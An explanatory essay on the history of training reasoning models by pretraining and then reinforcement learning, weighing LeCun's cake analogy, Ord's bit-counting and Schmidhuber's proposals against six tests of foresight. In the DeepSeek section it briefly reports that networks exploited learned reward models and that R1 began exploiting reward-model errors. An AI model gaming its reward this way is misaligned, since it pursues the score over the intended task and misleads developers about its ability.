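# Who foresaw pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning

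## How reasoning models are trained, and six tests for a claim to have foreseen it

A reasoning model is an AI system that answers questions in ordinary language and writes out a long line of thought before answering. The American company OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024, and the rest of the industry soon adopted the same method. In the first stage, pretraining, engineers train a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights) to predict human data, mostly text. In the second, reinforcement learning (RL), they train the same network by trial and reward. Neither technique was new in 2024, and some researchers had combined them, on paper or in small experiments, years before the combination succeeded. Several people have since claimed or received credit for foreseeing it. Judging such claims requires some understanding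 of the method, because a remark can sound like a description of it but leave out an essential part.

### Prediction, imitation and reward

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During pretraining, engineers feed the model a passage from a web page or a book, compare its probabilities with the actual next token, and adjust the weights to make that token slightly more probable. In symbols, they minimise the sum of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ over all positions $t$ in the text. The correct answer is always the next token in the text, so nobody has to label anything. Older papers therefore call the procedure unsupervised learning, and newer ones call it self-supervised.

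A network that predicts text well has absorbed grammar, facts and a good deal of how people work through problems, but it still only continues text. If asked a question, it may produce three more, since lists of questions are common on the web. Engineers usually fix this with imitation, also known as supervised fine-tuning, in which they keep the same prediction objective but train the network on a much smaller collection of good answers. Imitation is stable and takes little compute, but it can only improve a model so far. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, points out that answers written by people often leave out the checking and second thoughts that led to them, so a model that copies the answers isn't trained on those steps.

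RL does not need an example answer to imitate. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models, Lambert summarises it as a short cycle of sampling several answers to each question, shifting the weights towards the correct ones, and repeating, often with the same questions. The results depend on how the answers are judged. A request to explain opportunity cost has no single right answer, so people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If the question asks for the sum of all primes below 20, a few lines of code can extract the final number from the response and return 1 if it is 77 and 0 if it is not. Code can also score programs by running a set of tests on them. A reward computed by this kind of check is called a checkable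 reward.

DeepSeek's own algorithm shows how scores turn into changed behaviour. For each question the model writes 16 answers, with rewards $r_1$ to $r_{16}$. Each answer then gets an "advantage", its reward measured against the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose two of the sixteen answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so each right answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers it, by less, for those in the wrong ones. A cap limits how much one update can change these probabilities, and a penalty grows as the network drifts from a recent copy of itself. If all sixteen answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is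 zero and the network learns nothing from the question.

### Why prediction has to come first

That last case is why pretraining comes before reinforcement learning. Suppose the only correct answer to a question is a particular string of 20 tokens. An untrained network spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 possible tokens, so it produces the whole answer once in $50{,}000^{20}$ tries, or about $10^{94}$, which is too rare for any computer to find by chance. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.5 succeeds with probability $0.5^{20}$, about once in a million tries. At 0.9 per token, it succeeds with probability $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$, about once in eight.

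These odds are easier to judge against the size of a real training run. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first of its two reasoning models, for 10,400 steps with 512 sampled answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers in total.

| Probability of each correct token | Chance of a correct 20-token answer | Correct answers expected in 5.3 million tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 (untrained) | 1 in $10^{94}$ | none |
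| 0.5 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 5 |
| 0.9 | about 1 in 8 | about 650,000 |

RL goes from hopeless to easy somewhere between the second and third rows, and learning to predict human text moves a network down the table. The calculation is greatly simplified, since real questions accept many wordings and a reasoning model can reach the right result by many routes, some of them thousands of tokens long. RL from scratch can still work in some domains, such as board games. Two programs that play at random still finish with a winner, so they have a reward to learn from at the start, whereas open-ended language has no such built-in reward.

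Experiments support the argument, with complications. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) pretrained a small, one-billion-weight model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and started RL from each copy. After only 4 billion tokens, RL raised the share of grade-school maths problems the model solved at the first attempt from about 2% to about 18%. That is surprisingly early, though a fifth of the pretraining data was high-quality mathematics, and the 18% comes from the best of four runs. When RL started between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs improved a great deal and others hardly at all, even though they differed only in their random starting numbers. This instability disappeared after about 10 billion tokens. On competition problems, RL helped at every stage but never did as well as training the model to imitate worked solutions.

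Guo and colleagues met the same barrier when they first tried RL on models of 7 and 16 billion weights. These models made no meaningful gain on a hard mathematics exam and grew repetitive as their answers got longer. Models of 32 billion weights and up did improve. The researchers concluded that RL needs a sufficiently large base model, but one of their later experiments complicates that conclusion. A 7-billion-weight model that another company had pretrained specially for mathematics reached 22.3% on the exam after RL, against 7.9% for the version trained to follow instructions. Pretraining data therefore seems to matter as well as size. The researchers' explanation of their main result also supports this. They say the web pages in the pretraining data held so much mathematics and code that the network could already produce plausible attempts for RL to select from.

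### From o1 to the agents of 2026

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) attributes the model's ability to a large-scale RL algorithm acting on its chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. According to OpenAI, RL taught the model to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when stuck. Accuracy rose smoothly with more RL and also rose when the finished model had longer to think. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school maths students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary chat model at the time, averaged 12%.

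The comparison is striking but loose, since GPT-4o was a separate product and not o1 before its RL. OpenAI also published little about how it trained o1, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted. CSET reported that some observers believed o1 had learned partly from human examples of step-by-step reasoning.

DeepSeek published the missing details in January 2025. To train R1-Zero, it applied RL directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, with no imitation stage in between. It prompted the network to reason first and then answer. Fixed rules computed the reward, which gave equal weight to a correct result and the requested layout. DeepSeek's engineers avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen networks exploit such models. During RL, R1-Zero's score on the same AIME exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is a cleaner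 measurement than OpenAI's because it compares the same network before and after RL.

As the scores rose, the answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words of self-correction such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. Guo and colleagues present this as reasoning that the network developed unprompted. Two facts weaken this claim. One of the jumps in accuracy and length came when the engineers doubled the permitted length of an answer, so part of the growth came from a change of settings. Also, although nobody showed the network worked solutions during RL, its pretraining data contained many, including some web pages with answers that OpenAI's models had written. The experiment on the 7-billion-weight mathematics model addressed this second problem. That model's pretraining predated o1, so it could not have picked up a reasoning model's habits from the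 web, and RL still improved it.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the company trained R1, the model meant for the public, by alternating imitation with RL. It started with a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. The resulting model followed instructions better than R1-Zero but scored 59.0% on AIME, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%. A round of RL raised the score to 74.0%. The company then had the model generate many solutions, kept the correct ones, and trained a fresh copy of the pretrained network on about 600,000 of them, along with 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks. A last round of RL combined checkable rewards with reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used the preference rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because with more such steps the model began to exploit the reward model's errors.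 The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME.

Lambert lists more than twenty reports on reasoning models from 2025, many of which describe some variant of this recipe. OpenAI has kept describing its method in nearly the same words. Its documentation for GPT-5 (2025) and GPT-5.6 (2026) and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) all state that its reasoning models "are trained to reason through reinforcement learning". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under European law, covers the other half of the method, pretraining. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text over all stages of training, including the web archive Common Crawl, reference works and source code, along with synthetic text from earlier models. Anthropic gives a similar account of the data behind its Claude Fable 5.

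The tasks that reasoning models performed changed between 2024 and 2026. o1 solved exam problems, while GPT-6 Astra works as an agent, acting through a computer over many steps. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model fills in forms, installs and tests software, and produces finished spreadsheets. It scored 72.6% on one test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes a task. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had improved most over its predecessor in autonomous coding, computer use and long stretches of office work. A forecast made before 2022 could therefore be right about exam questions, about agents, or about both.

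### The six tests

Six features separate a forecast of this path from a remark that merely resembles it.

1. Order of stages. Pretraining comes first and RL second, in one network. A proposal for two networks, one that predicts and another that acts, is a relative of the method, and so is a plan to start with RL and add language afterwards.

2. Broad human text. The pretraining data has to cover human writing at large. A network that first studies expert games and then improves by playing has the right order of stages, but it begins with competence in one game, while R1-Zero began with some acquaintance with nearly everything people write about.

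3. Scale of RL. The claim has to treat RL on many tasks as a source of new ability, and more than a way to polish manners. R1's own development shows the difference. The last round of RL raised its score on a test of how well users would like its answers from 62.1 to 87.6 and its AIME score by less than two points; R1-Zero's RL had raised AIME by more than sixty.

4. Source of reward. The reward comes from human judgement, automatic checks or both, and any of the three will do, provided that the author names one. "Train it with RL" leaves out the hardest part of the design.

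5. Learned reasoning. The model reasons at length before it answers, and training is what made it do so. A separate search program wrapped around a language model meets this only in part. DeepSeek tried such a search, in the style of the game-playing program AlphaGo, and could not get it to keep improving the model.

6. Commitment. The author gives a date, a probability or at least a firm expectation. "One could also try RL" is an idea, possibly a very good one, but it would have been just as true had nothing come of it.

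The third test uses the phrase "new ability", and researchers still disagree about whether RL produces new abilities. Some think it only makes a network do reliably what it could already do occasionally. The evidence is mixed. In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, RL after imitation raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt but slightly lowered the share solved at least once in 32 attempts, which fits the sceptical view. RL applied directly to the pretrained network raised both shares. A forecaster can be credited with foresight before this disagreement is settled. Someone who wrote in 2020 that RL would take language models well past what pretraining and imitation could reach was right about what users and competitors would see, whichever mechanism is responsible.

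A simple count of tests passed would mislead, because some tests are harder than others and their difficulty changed over time. By the end of 2020, networks pretrained on broad text were already famous, so expecting more of them took little foresight. Only a minority expected RL on top of them to matter a great deal until much later. The third and sixth tests therefore deserve the most weight. Lambert makes a related point that rewarding a model for correct answers is close to the textbook definition of RL, and that o1 and R1 changed how much of it developers did and where in training they put it.

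### Why a claim needs a dated document

Every test requires a text from the time, with a date that others can confirm and wording that nobody has since revised, because even honest people misremember what they expected. Before President Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students for the probability of various outcomes, and later asked them to recall their figures. Their paper *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975) reports that, for outcomes the students believed had happened, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. A researcher who recalls in 2025 having planned the whole path in 2018 may be sincere and still be making the same mistake, and without a document from the time nobody can measure it.

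Documents do not settle everything, because a generous reader can find a forecast in a vague sentence. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), graded 147 of his own forecasts for 2009 and found 86% entirely or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had volunteers grade Kurzweil's forecasts for the same year, and reported in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) that they found fewer than half true or even weakly true. The best protection is to fix the criteria before reading the old texts and to apply them equally to admired and obscure authors. It also helps to read terms as they were used at the time. In a 2016 talk, for example, "unsupervised learning" might mean predicting video, and a reader who takes it to mean "pretraining on the web" credits the speaker with a forecast they never made.

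Selection also weakens the evidence, because people look for early statements of the idea that won and seldom for equally confident statements of ideas that lost. If a hundred researchers each name one of twenty possible routes at random, about five will name the right one, and all five will have a dated document recording it. A single correct prediction is therefore weak evidence of judgement. It is stronger evidence if the author explained why this route would beat the others, or staked money or a career on it, and weaker if the author recommended six other routes that year. It also counts for less if most informed people expected the same thing at the time.

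To count as early foresight, a claim must have been made by the end of 2021. In early 2022 OpenAI published its work on InstructGPT, a language model trained with pretraining, then imitation, then RLHF. From then on, anyone could see the outline of the two-stage path in an existing recipe, and the open question was how far RL would go. Texts from later in 2022 still predate o1 by about two years, so they can be credited, with their dates, for answering that question.

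## A conference metaphor: LeCun's cake with a reinforcement-learning cherry

In December 2016 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then ran Facebook's AI research, compared intelligence to a cake at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He said that unsupervised learning was most of the cake, supervised learning was the icing, and RL was the cherry. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) records the wording and calls the image one of the field's most popular memes. Other writers, including the essayist Gwern Branwen in 2020, later used it to discuss language models.

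LeCun's cake now resembles how companies train a chatbot. In *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture covering systems up to April 2026, Lambert matches each layer to a stage of training. Predicting internet text is the cake, imitating good answers is the icing, and RLHF, followed later by checkable rewards, is the cherry. The match is good, but Lambert made it in hindsight. LeCun was ranking three kinds of learning by how much information each gives a machine, not necessarily the order in which to use them.

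### Versions from 2016 to 2019

The metaphor is at least ten months older than the NIPS talk. In *L'apprentissage Profond*, an inaugural lecture at the Collège de France on 4 February, LeCun (2016) showed a slide with the cherry, the icing, the cake and the same estimates of information as later slides. In March, after DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol, LeCun used the cake to dispute a claim that true AI needed no more big breakthroughs. Researchers could make the icing and the cherry, he wrote, "but we don't know how to make the cake". In the same comment, quoted in Information Age's *DeepMind's AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook's AI chief*, he mentions his "previous statements", which may mean the February lecture or something older. By the end of the year the image was familiar enough for AYLIEN's *Highlights of NIPS 2016* to call it "infamous".

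In January 2017 LeCun showed the cake again in his slides for *A Path to AI*. The bottom layer is now a *génoise*, a French sponge, and the cherry is "pure" reinforcement learning. He headed the next slide "Not a jab at RL" and noted that Facebook's laboratory worked on RL itself and had won a 2016 competition for programs that play the shooting game Doom. On the same slide, though, he criticized model-free RL, the kind producing most of the headlines. In model-free RL a machine learns by trial without first learning how the world responds, and LeCun wrote that it worked in games but not really outside them.

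At an engineering conference in February 2019, LeCun replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised". He explained the change that year in *Yann LeCun*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said specialists took "unsupervised learning" to mean older methods such as sorting data into clusters, while the public imagined machines teaching themselves with nobody in charge. The training algorithms were ordinary supervised ones, he said, but the answers came from hidden parts of the input. His idea had not changed, but by 2019 he could point to language models as successful examples.

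### The argument from bits

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. LeCun's slides estimate how many bits each kind of learning asks a machine to predict:

| Layer | What the machine predicts | Information per sample |
|---|---|---|
| RL (cherry) | an occasional reward, a single number | a few bits, for some samples |
| Supervised learning (icing) | a category or a few numbers | 10 to 10,000 bits |
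| Unsupervised learning (cake) | any hidden part of the input, such as the next frames of a video | millions of bits |

In the Paris lecture, LeCun argued that only prediction supplies enough information to set the billions of weights in a large network. Supervised learning would take too much labelling, and RL would take too many trials.

He credited the underlying calculation to Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto and Google researcher, who made it in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014) dates the session to November of that year, and LeCun added that Hinton had been making the point since the late 1970s. A human brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses, the adjustable connections between neurons, and a person lives for about $10^9$ seconds. Dividing one by the other gives

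$$\frac{10^{14}\ \text{synapses}}{10^{9}\ \text{seconds}} = 10^{5}\ \text{synapses per second of life.}$$

If experience sets the synapses, it has to supply about 100,000 constraints every second. Corrections from parents and teachers don't arrive that often, and neither do pleasure and pain. Only the senses deliver data at that rate, so Hinton concluded that most learning must be unsupervised.

The calculation assumes that a learner needs roughly as much data as it has adjustable parameters. LeCun had reason to doubt this. When Fridman asked him for the most surprising idea in deep learning, he said that enormous networks learn well from relatively little data, even though older textbooks warned against having more parameters than examples. The calculation also leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth. It makes a good case that rewards provide little information, but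 a weaker case that a machine needs anywhere near 100,000 constraints a second.

RL researchers disputed the size of the cherry. DeepMind researchers responded with a picture of a cake covered in cherries, and Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley showed it at NIPS in 2017, joking that he preferred his cake that way. Synced reports that his serious point was about a technique called Hindsight Experience Replay. Suppose a robot tries to push a block to one spot and it ends up at another. In ordinary RL, the attempt counts as a failure and the robot learns almost nothing from it. In hindsight replay, the second spot is treated as if it had been the goal, so the failed attempt becomes a successful example of moving the block there.

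This answers the complaint that rewards are rare. But the extra information comes from observing where the block went, and LeCun also wanted machines to learn from observation. Abbeel had found a way for RL to use some of the cake's information, so the two positions were closer than the jokes made them seem.

### The same count for a reasoning model

LeCun's "few bits" can be made exact for a model that earns a checkable reward. If the model passes a task with probability $p$, learning whether it passed conveys on average

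$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\ \text{bits.}$$

This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when $p$ is one half. A question the model gets right twice in sixteen attempts yields about 0.54 bits per attempt, and one it gets right once in a hundred yields about 0.08. The length of the attempt doesn't matter, so a model may write 20,000 tokens of reasoning and receive less than one bit.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero sampled about 5.3 million answers during RL, so the correctness rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits, or two-thirds of a megabyte. The reward for correct layout could at most double that. The underlying network was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At an estimated 3 bits each (explained below), these held about 44 trillion bits, or 5.5 terabytes. By this measure, the cake (pretraining) was some eight million times the size of the cherry (RL), yet RL raised the model's AIME score by more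 than sixty points.

So few bits can have such a large effect because pretraining has already made good attempts fairly likely. Singling out one 20-token answer takes about 312 bits for an untrained network with 50,000 tokens to choose from, but only 20 for a network that gives each correct token a probability of one half. LeCun's argument is therefore strong against RL from scratch. It also shows that when RL follows pretraining, pretraining has to supply most of the knowledge, but it gives little indication of how much RL can improve performance.

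Counting bits also fails to rank different kinds of prediction. By the same estimate, a passage of 1,000 tokens holds about 3,000 bits. That is within the icing's range on LeCun's table and far below the millions of bits in a video clip, yet text prediction produced broadly capable systems first. LeCun called the bits in the cake "unreliable" on his January 2017 slides, and much of what a camera records, such as the exact movement of leaves, is of little use beyond predicting the video itself.

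### Toby Ord on the inefficiency of RL

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord updated the argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Ord counts bits per token processed, because that is closer to the cost of training. Naming one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Knowing which tokens are common reduces this to about 11, and knowing the preceding text reduces it to about 3 for most of pretraining. As a check, he assumes that GPT-4 has about $10^{12}$ weights, which could store about $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits, and that it was trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens, which also gives about 3 bits of storage per token.

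For RL, Ord assumes that a reasoning model of o1's generation writes at least 10,000 tokens per attempt. DeepSeek's models averaged 12,000 tokens, and later 23,000, on exam problems. One bit at the end of 10,000 tokens is 0.0001 bits per token. Agents get even less information per token. On software and research tasks from the evaluation group METR, OpenAI's o3 used about 16 million tokens per task, counting both what it read and what it wrote. Ord guesses that a million tokens of written output would have been enough, which lowers the figure to a millionth of a bit per token. He concludes that the move to RL cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000, though the upper end depends on his guess about o3.

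Ord's figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and no model learns that much. Partial credit can give a model more information per attempt, and some bits are more useful than others, since whether an attempt worked nearly always matters and the wording of a hasty web comment rarely does. He attributes RL's success in 2025 to its ability to teach narrow skills to great depth, while pretraining gives breadth. DeepMind's early game-playing programs became superhuman at single Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Ord therefore expects reasoning models to improve most on the subjects their developers chose, with fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared in GPT-3 and GPT-4.

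Some evidence points against that last step. Two of the projects in Lambert's lecture found that RL on text-only reasoning improved their models' performance on images. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, a June 2025 report from the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that o3 became good at working out where a photograph was taken, although nobody had trained it for that. These are only a few cases, and both image reasoning and geography draw heavily on pretraining, but they show more transfer than the Atari comparison would suggest.

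A low yield also does not mean that returns from RL shrink faster than returns from pretraining. If an RL token always taught a ten-thousandth as much as a pretraining token, a given improvement would take ten thousand times as many tokens, but the number needed for each further improvement would grow at the same rate as in pretraining. Returns shrink faster only if the yield keeps falling. Ord has a reason to expect that, because developers are moving to longer tasks, but they are also looking for richer rewards. Xiaomi, for instance, trained its MiMo-V2-Flash model with a signal on every token. These signals amount to Abbeel's many cherries, though they came from other neural networks, which specialised in mathematics, code and other subjects. Lambert describes this approach as more efficient than rewarding only the final result.

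### How large the cherry has grown

LeCun's proportions referred to information, but people soon read them as proportions of effort or computing power. For several years they were accurate in that sense too. In a passage that Ord quotes, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes the models of 2020 to 2023 as pretrained on internet text "with a tiny bit of other training on top".

The first reasoning models did little to change this. If each answer averaged 10,000 tokens, Ord's round figure, R1-Zero generated about 53 billion tokens during RL, or 0.4% of the number its base model processed in pretraining. RL's share of the compute would have been higher, since a model processes a passage all at once but generates tokens one at a time. For Olmo 3, an openly documented model from late 2025, Lambert reports that generating the answers took 5 to 14 times as much compute as learning from them.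 In June 2025, SemiAnalysis still described the laboratories' spending on RL as generally small compared with pretraining.

A month later xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart that put RL compute roughly level with pretraining compute. The chart was promotional, but it is the clearest public sign that the two had become comparable at any company. A later SemiAnalysis report, *RL Environments and RL for Science*, states that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained network, GPT-4o, so that 18 months of improvement came from work done after pretraining. If so, RL's share of recent progress was far larger than its share of the compute. Public figures for 2026 are no better. Lambert writes only that with agents RL "may be more than just the cherry in compute", and leaves the future balance open.

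Dan Roberts, a physicist who had joined OpenAI in 2024, told an investors' event in May 2025 that the company wanted to overturn LeCun's meme completely, by keeping a cake of the same size and crushing it under a giant cherry. The recording appeared as Sequoia Capital's *9 Years to AGI* (2025), and this account follows a Chinese transcript, *九年內實現AGI* (2025). Before putting up LeCun's slide, Roberts showed bars for training compute in which GPT-4o was all pretraining, o1 had a little RL and o3 had perhaps somewhat more. In some future model, RL would dwarf everything else. He warned that the bars were schematic, and joked that OpenAI's press team had blacked out the slide describing its plan.

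Roberts called this a contrarian view eight months after o1, which suggests that the field had hardly expected RL to dominate. Roberts's version still keeps the whole cake from LeCun's picture under the cherry.

### LeCun's own view of RL and language models

In his 2019 interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun objected that RL needs far more practice than people do. He said the best methods that learned by trial alone needed about 80 hours of play to match what a person achieves at an Atari game in 15 minutes, and DeepMind's StarCraft program had needed the equivalent of 200 years. A car trained this way would drive off a cliff many times before it learned not to, whereas a person can learn to drive in 20 or 30 hours because they already know that things fall.

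He nevertheless said there was "no conflict" between RL and self-supervised learning, which he saw as "a preliminary to all of the above", a list that included reinforcement, supervised and imitation learning. That remark is the closest he came to describing pretraining followed by RL. As the next approach, he preferred model-based RL, in which a machine learns to predict the consequences of its actions and uses those predictions to plan.

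LeCun was less enthusiastic about language models. He said that networks that fill in missing words had a "shadow understanding" of text, and that human-level intelligence would require connecting language to the physical world. He explained that text had worked before video because a network can assign a probability to each of 100,000 possible words, but nobody knew how to do the same for every possible image. Video predictors therefore averaged the possible futures and produced a blur. He expected the real advance to come from solving that problem. The success of language models does not seem to have changed his mind. A profile published with a recording of his 2018 keynote *Learning World Models* describes him as Meta's former chief AI scientist and as arguing in 2025 for an approach that goes beyond language models.

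### The cake and the six tests

LeCun deserves partial credit for foreseeing the order of the stages. In the abstract for his NIPS keynote, *Predictive Learning*, he called predictive models of the world a necessary component of model-based planning and RL, and by 2019 he was saying that prediction comes first. The design he drew in January 2017 had separate modules for predicting the world, choosing actions and judging outcomes, whereas a reasoning model has a single network. He came closer to the single-network approach in the Paris lecture, where he listed combining the three kinds of learning in one algorithm as an unsolved problem.

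A broad range of human writing was never central to LeCun's plan. The abstract lists text after images and videos, and the slides include missing words among the blanks a machine should learn to fill, but the example under the cake is always video. His favoured method in January 2017 was adversarial training, in which one network produces predictions and another is trained to distinguish them from real data. The approach that succeeded used neither video nor adversarial training in its first stage.

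In the Paris lecture, LeCun proposed that machines should "crave positive feedback from trusted human trainers". A year later he suggested a trainable objective that would learn to estimate what those trainers value, which is close to the reward model in RLHF. He offered both as ways to make AI safe and never connected them with the cherry.

LeCun's account of reasoning differs from what o1 does. In 2017 he equated reasoning with running a model of the world forward and choosing the action with the lowest predicted cost. Two years later he told Fridman that a chain of reasoning needs a working memory and repeated steps, and that a transformer, the design behind modern language models, can take only as many steps as it has layers. He had identified a real limit, but he was looking for a solution in new architectures, whereas reasoning models get around it by writing down intermediate results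 and reading them back.

The last two tests, the scale of RL and commitment, are the hardest. LeCun gave no date or probability, but he was firm about the importance of predictive learning, and said in 2019 that the future lay in self-supervised learning with "massive amounts of data and very large networks". His forecast of pretraining was bold in 2016, and it was right. He was just as firm that RL would remain a small part of the whole, which was true of the chatbots of 2022 and 2023 but not of the systems that came after them.

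## Research proposals that joined a learned predictor to reward-driven reasoning

LeCun thought of reasoning as running a model of the world forward and choosing the action with the best predicted outcome. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, had designed systems that worked this way in 1990, but had come to think the approach too crude. Such a system simulates each possible future moment by moment, whereas people planning a trip think about the flight and the hotel and skip the rest. Two months before LeCun presented his cake analogy in Paris, Schmidhuber's *On Learning to Think* (2015) proposed that a machine should learn, by trial and reward, how to consult its own predictor.

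### A controller that learns to question its predictor

The design has two recurrent neural networks, meaning networks whose units feed back into one another and so carry a memory from one moment to the next. One of them, M, is a model of the world. At each step it receives whatever the machine senses, including any reward, along with the machine's latest action, and it predicts what the machine will sense next. Training reduces M's squared error over the machine's whole recorded history:

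$$E(t) = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t-1} \lVert pred(\tau+1) - sense(\tau+1) \rVert^2$$

A further penalty counts the bits needed to describe M itself, so that M looks for regularities and doesn't memorise noise.

The other network, C, is the controller. It is much smaller than M, chooses the actions, and learns from reward. Schmidhuber suggests training it either by artificial evolution, which makes random changes and keeps the ones that help, or by policy gradients, the family of methods to which DeepSeek's algorithm belongs. Training alternates between the two networks:

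1. Give both networks their starting weights.
2. Freeze M.
3. Let C act, drawing on M if that helps, and train C towards higher reward.
4. Unfreeze M and retrain it on the longer history, in what Schmidhuber calls a "sleep phase".
5. Go back to step 2.

The 2015 version changed how C uses M. In the 1990 version, M only stood in for the world, so that C could train on its predictions. In the 2015 version, trainable connections run from C to M and back. C can send a pattern of activity into M, read the output, and send another, both before and while acting. One extra unit lets C block sensory input so that M processes only C's queries. C learns which queries are useful only through reward, which reinforces the exchanges that led to success. Schmidhuber hoped these exchanges would come to include planning in broad steps and reasoning by analogy.

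He based this expectation on algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces something. Let $K(q \mid p)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces $q$ given $p$. If $p$ is what M has learned and $q$ is the solution to a new task, a small $K(q \mid p)$ means that little remains to be found. Suppose that solving a task from scratch takes a 40-bit program, but a 15-bit program is enough when it can use what M has learned. Trying every program could take $2^{40}$ attempts (about 1.1 trillion) from scratch, but $2^{15}$ (32,768) with M. Pretraining helps RL on language models for much the same reason.

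The argument holds only if M contains something relevant and C can get at it easily. Schmidhuber admits that M may be hard for C to use, and that C may then learn to ignore it. He reports that in earlier work on program search, reusing old solutions made the search for solutions to harder problems 1,000 times faster. The 2015 report, whose ideas come from an autumn 2014 grant proposal, contains no experiments, but Schmidhuber promised results in separate papers.

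One example in the report comes close to the two-stage path, because a network learns first from a record of human behaviour and reward comes second. The predictor, M, learns to predict videos of people putting toys into boxes, or to summarise the videos in text. Its weights are then frozen, and the controller, C, learns to make a robot do the same task. The robot's arms may look nothing like human ones, but M already represents the typical movements, so C should need far less practice. Everywhere else in the report, M learns mainly from the machine's own experience. Schmidhuber also wanted C to earn extra reward for experiments that improve M's predictions, as a scientist might drop apples to learn about gravity.

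### Merging the two networks

The 2015 design kept the reward-trained part small because Schmidhuber doubted that trial and error could train a large one. He wrote that evolution could directly train networks of a few hundred or a few thousand weights, and that his group had reached about a million with a compressed encoding. His 2018 paper, *One Big Net For Everything*, proposed a way to get the results of trial and error into a large network, using a single network called ONE that both predicts and acts.

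When a new task arrives, a copy of ONE attempts it by trial and reward. A second copy, with ONE's original untrained weights, gets the same amount of time, in case earlier learning hinders the first copy. Once a copy succeeds, the system stores a record of its successful runs. ONE then "dreams", training by ordinary gradient methods to reproduce those runs along with records of its older skills, so that it doesn't forget them. It also learns to predict what happened in all the stored trials, including the failures. This retraining requires no further interaction with the world, which is usually the part that takes the most resources.

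A maze with spoken commands shows why both phases are needed. Reward-driven evolution would take far too long to discover speech recognition, but it can easily find a behaviour that always heads for the north-east corner, and later another that always heads for the north-west. Retraining ONE to imitate successful runs of both, with the commands that accompanied them, then teaches it which behaviour goes with each command and makes the behaviours dependable.

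The report also describes how to handle tasks that are too hard at first. The system gives each task a fixed amount of time, sets the failures aside, and returns to them after ONE has learned something else. If it solves none of them, it doubles the time. DeepSeek's algorithm has the same problem with questions the model never gets right.

### Schmidhuber's claim on DeepSeek

On 31 January 2025, soon after DeepSeek published R1, Schmidhuber (2025) wrote in a post preserved as *20250131 Schmidhuber tweet* that DeepSeek "uses elements of the 2015 reinforcement learning prompt engineer" and of its 2018 refinement. He called the result "a distilled chain of thought system". "Prompt engineer" is a modern name for C; the 2015 report refers to queries and answers. On the report's tenth anniversary, Boston Global Forum's *Learning to Think* (2025) credited it with anticipating today's chain-of-thought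 systems.

| | Schmidhuber, 2015 | Schmidhuber, 2018 | DeepSeek's R1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for prediction | mainly the machine's own experience | mainly the machine's own experience | 14.8 trillion tokens of text |
| What reward trains | a small controller and its links to a frozen predictor | a copy of the network, or units added to it | the pretrained network itself |
| Form of the reasoning | patterns of activity | patterns of activity | written words |
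| Imitation of successful runs | no | yes, after each new skill | yes, between rounds of RL |
| Experiments | none | none | yes |

Schmidhuber's 2015 report best matches the later method in how the machine learns to reason. He wanted reward to shape the reasoning itself. He considered a fixed procedure that simulates many possible futures and picks the best, but chose not to limit the system to it. Shaping reasoning with reward worked for DeepSeek, while a fixed search did not. On the fifth of the six tests, learned reasoning, the report does better than anything LeCun wrote in those years.

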